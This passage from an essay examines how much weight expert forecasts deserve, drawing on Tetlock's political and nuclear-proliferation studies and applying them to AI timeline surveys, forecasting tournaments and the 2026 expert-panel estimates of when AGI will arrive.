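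In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast emphasises technical knowledge. A newspaper reader can follow a border dispute fairly well but may misjudge how far a weapons programme has progressed. Poast still concluded that expertise "appears overrated", because it made no difference on more than half of the questions.

Etel Solingen suggested that the generalists had relied on a popular theory that states with dangerous neighbours and enough technology eventually seek nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues checked eight countries that fitted this description but did not go nuclear. The generalists gave six of them a higher chance of doing so than the specialists did, such as 10% against 5% for Japan. The gap was larger for the three countries that did go nuclear. The specialists gave these countries chances of 71% to 75%, while the generalists gave them 51% to 54%.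 The specialists were better at both recognising real dangers and dismissing false ones, but they also made mistakes, such as giving Iran a 52% chance.

Poast also questioned whether yes-or-no forecasts are the right ones to score. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability and war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so Poast thinks it unfair to count the prediction as a failure. It can't count as a success either, since nobody saw what would have happened without NATO.

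### How much the 25-year results can bear

The samples were very small, and the specialists' success at spotting new nuclear powers depends on three countries. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. Their scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round small risks to zero or 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

Many of the questions were easy. Few people in 1997 would have expected Sweden or Brazil to test a bomb, and every such question raised the AUC of anyone who paid attention to the news. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They answer that the specialists still beat the generalists when the hard cases are limited to the three countries that went nuclear. That test is weak because all three events happened, so whoever gave higher probabilities wins. Their check that adds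 Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria is more persuasive, since a forecaster who expected proliferation everywhere would lose points on those four.

The results also come from a single run of history. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the generalists put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the generalists would have scored better, so we can't tell from the outcome which group judged the risk correctly.

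## What the line can and cannot say about AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Forecasters often give a median year, by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. These forecasts can take decades to score, so people who disagree about them often argue about whose judgment to trust, and some cite Tetlock.

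The chimp joke rarely appears in disputes about AI timelines. Writers more often appeal to Tetlock's research in general, as in the forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI*. Its author wants governments to set aside long-range forecasts of AI catastrophe, and claims that Tetlock supports the view that experts "consistently overestimate risks emanating from their field". The author adds that forecasts may be reasonable up to five years ahead but are almost useless for policy beyond that.

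Tetlock's results support both claims only weakly. His experts overpredicted change, which is not the same as overestimating danger. In his 25-year study, the nuclear specialists put the risk of nuclear use in combat lower than the generalists did. The second claim overstates how accurate five-year forecasts were, and Tetlock hardly tested longer ones in his book.

Other writers use Tetlock's later work on superforecasters, people who scored in about the top 2% of a forecasting tournament. In 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a writer who considers AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility warns that skill at forecasting near-term events may not extend to a radically new technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make nearly the same point in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that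 Tetlock's methods improve geopolitical forecasts, but argue that no training helps when there is little evidence to work from.

### From political experts to AI researchers

Tetlock's average expert forecast slightly better than chance, and the foxes did better still. The chimp joke therefore doesn't show that AI researchers' timelines contain no information, because that argument assumes experts do no better than chance. The corrected premise would support only the weaker conclusion that AI timelines might contain little information.

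Even that requires generalizing a long way from Tetlock's experts to AI researchers. He mostly asked about governments and economies over the next five years, and he supplied the possible answers. An AI timeline gives a date, perhaps decades away, for something that has never happened. His 25-year study suggests that how much expertise helps in forecasting that far ahead depends on the subject, since specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear proliferation but not on border changes.

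There is also no agreed chimp baseline for when AGI will arrive, because the baseline depends on how the question divides the possible dates. Suppose the options are by 2035, from 2036 to 2060, and after 2060 or never. Equal probabilities give a 33% chance of AGI by 2035. If the options are instead by 2030, from 2031 to 2035, and after 2035 or never, the same method gives a 67% chance by 2035.

Extrapolating with Laplace's rule of succession has a similar problem, because the result depends on the start date. The rule estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. For something that has never happened, the median remaining wait is about as long as the wait to date. Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, gives a median in the late 2090s, while counting from 2012, when the deep-learning boom began, gives about 2041.

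If AI timelines contained no information, they would favour neither early nor late dates. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), warns against reasoning that "We don't know that it's definitely soon, therefore it must be late", or the reverse. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* comes close to the first mistake by arguing that estimates of extinction risk should start from zero because humans have never gone extinct. The 80,000 Hours writer leans the other way, comparing AGI to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. That comparison is reasonable only if the experts know something, so people who accept the chimp argument can't use it.

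### The 95 predictions and a spreadsheet error

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) seemed to confirm that expertise made no difference to AI predictions. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 timelines published since the 1950s and assigned each a median date. They reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts. The most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years in the future.

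The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the dataset had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of, say, a model or a philosophical argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and three others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

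| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, but this doesn't show that any of them is accurate. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that predictions are biased towards early dates because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

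The finding about clustering held up better. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. Forecasters may therefore have been choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable, which would make the predicted date move later as time passed.

### How AI researchers' forecasts turned out

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they put the same questions to many researchers, including those who would never publish a prediction. Grace and her colleagues surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. They were about seventy years apart:

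| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 dates come from Alexander. The 2023 dates appear in *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of*, a forum post whose title refers to the later date. Quoting only 2047 or only 2116 can make the same researchers seem to expect AGI soon or in the distant future.

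*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes another effect of wording in the 2023 survey. When researchers were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks, their median answer was 20 years. When they were asked for the chance within 20 years, their median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% at 40 years, twice as long as under the first wording.

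Adamczewski combined the researchers' answers into a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the researchers put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

The surveys also covered 32 narrower milestones, some of which could be scored by 2023. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did surprisingly well. By Alexander's count, their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. They correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2023.

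The 2022 researchers did much worse, though they answered the same questions with six more years of evidence. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates, including three that AI had reached before the survey began. ChatGPT achieved five more within about three months, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

The count of nine early and none late exaggerates the bias, because every median date was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander wrote. His more persuasive result is that eight of the nine arrived before the date by which researchers gave them even a 10% chance of arriving. Well-calibrated forecasters would expect about three of the 32 milestones to arrive that early.

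Alexander suspects that researchers answer partly with whatever delay sounds right for a hard but possible problem. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. A habit of answering "about six years" would have produced good forecasts in 2016 and bad ones in 2022, so the first panel may have been lucky. The order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

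The largest revisions between the two surveys were in mathematics. The median forecast for when AI would prove new theorems as difficult as those in top journals moved from 2066 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2022 survey. For matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, the median moved from 2051 to 2027.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The surveys had no comparison group of skilled generalists, which Tetlock's study suggests is an important test. A tournament that he helped to organise in 2022 did have one. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions, and they published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

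Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that then occurred:

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
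| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists gave each result more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but still less than 50%. The four errors were not independent, because rapid progress in language models contributed to every result, and someone who did not foresee it would probably have been wrong about all of them.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. This ranking closely resembles the one Tetlock reported in 2005. Taking the median of many forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but it still didn't beat the rule that continued the trend.

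These forecasters expected too little progress in AI, whereas the political experts in the 2005 study had expected too much change. Taking "expect less change" as the lesson of Tetlock's book would therefore have made the AI forecasts worse. In politics, continuing the recent trend often means forecasting stability, but AI scores were already rising, so continuing the trend meant forecasting further progress.

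The same tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, however, including green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon capture in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the specialists' was 60 times. Some forecasts about AI have also been too optimistic. The 2016 researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and the 80,000 Hours writer notes that leaders of AI companies have often been too optimistic.

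Short-range forecasts made after ChatGPT's release have been better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The forecasters underestimated progress by about 13 percentage points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. These results show that people can forecast test scores within a year fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence about forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

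### What the expert panel expects now

The most recent large set of expert timelines comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast when AGI would arrive. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

Those dates depend on a demanding definition. The AI system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 standards.

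The forecast dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% in both groups. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. For experts, the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% than 50%, since half of 80% is 40%. By the same rough calculation, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The experts' range was also wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming AGI arrives this century.

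A question about what a panel will agree on can be settled clearly, but the answer is partly a forecast of other people's opinions. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* say the institute revised an earlier report after critics found an error involving this kind of question.

The panel's forecasts on other questions also vary widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions.

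In the 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters also predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. On 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left, the testing group METR reported a result of 3.1 hours, close to both medians.

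### Whether superforecasters deserve more trust on AI

Unlike most AI researchers, superforecasters have a record of scored forecasts. They also have less reason than AI companies to promote the technology. In the 2022 tournament they matched specialists overall while working outside their own fields. They also seem willing to change their minds. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their 2022 median for advanced AI as 2060, against 2046 for experts. By 2026 their median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts', although the two surveys defined the milestone differently.

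Their record on AI is less impressive. Their forecasts were further from the truth than the specialists' on all four results in the table, and according to the same post, there is limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects and distant dates. A superforecaster's usual strength is knowing how often similar events have happened, which is less useful when people disagree about which events are similar.

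Superforecasters also disagree among themselves. In 2023 Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group that had studied AI closely, gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. The 80,000 Hours writer compares this with the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave it a 25% chance by the late 2040s. Samotsvety's members knew more about AI, but people who already expect a great deal from AI are more likely to study it.

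*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock co-wrote, reports that superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments for four months without either side changing its views much. Accuracy on the 38 scored questions doesn't settle their disagreement either, because accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk.

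Narayanan and Kapoor think no track record could settle such disagreements when they concern very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is identical but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that we would need about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores which one is better. The number is so large partly because their two forecasters answer different questions, and about 80,000 forecasts would be enough if both answered the same ones. That is still far too many to be practical, but the problem applies much less to timelines, where forecasters disagree about probabilities such as 10% and 40%.

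Hickman (2024) replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting probabilities on rare or distant events can still help policymakers. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and so had a professional interest in that answer.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and specialists at 9%. If he has, both groups will score very badly, the superforecasters slightly worse. If he hasn't, their Brier scores on the question will differ by only 0.008, which is too little to show which group understood AI better.
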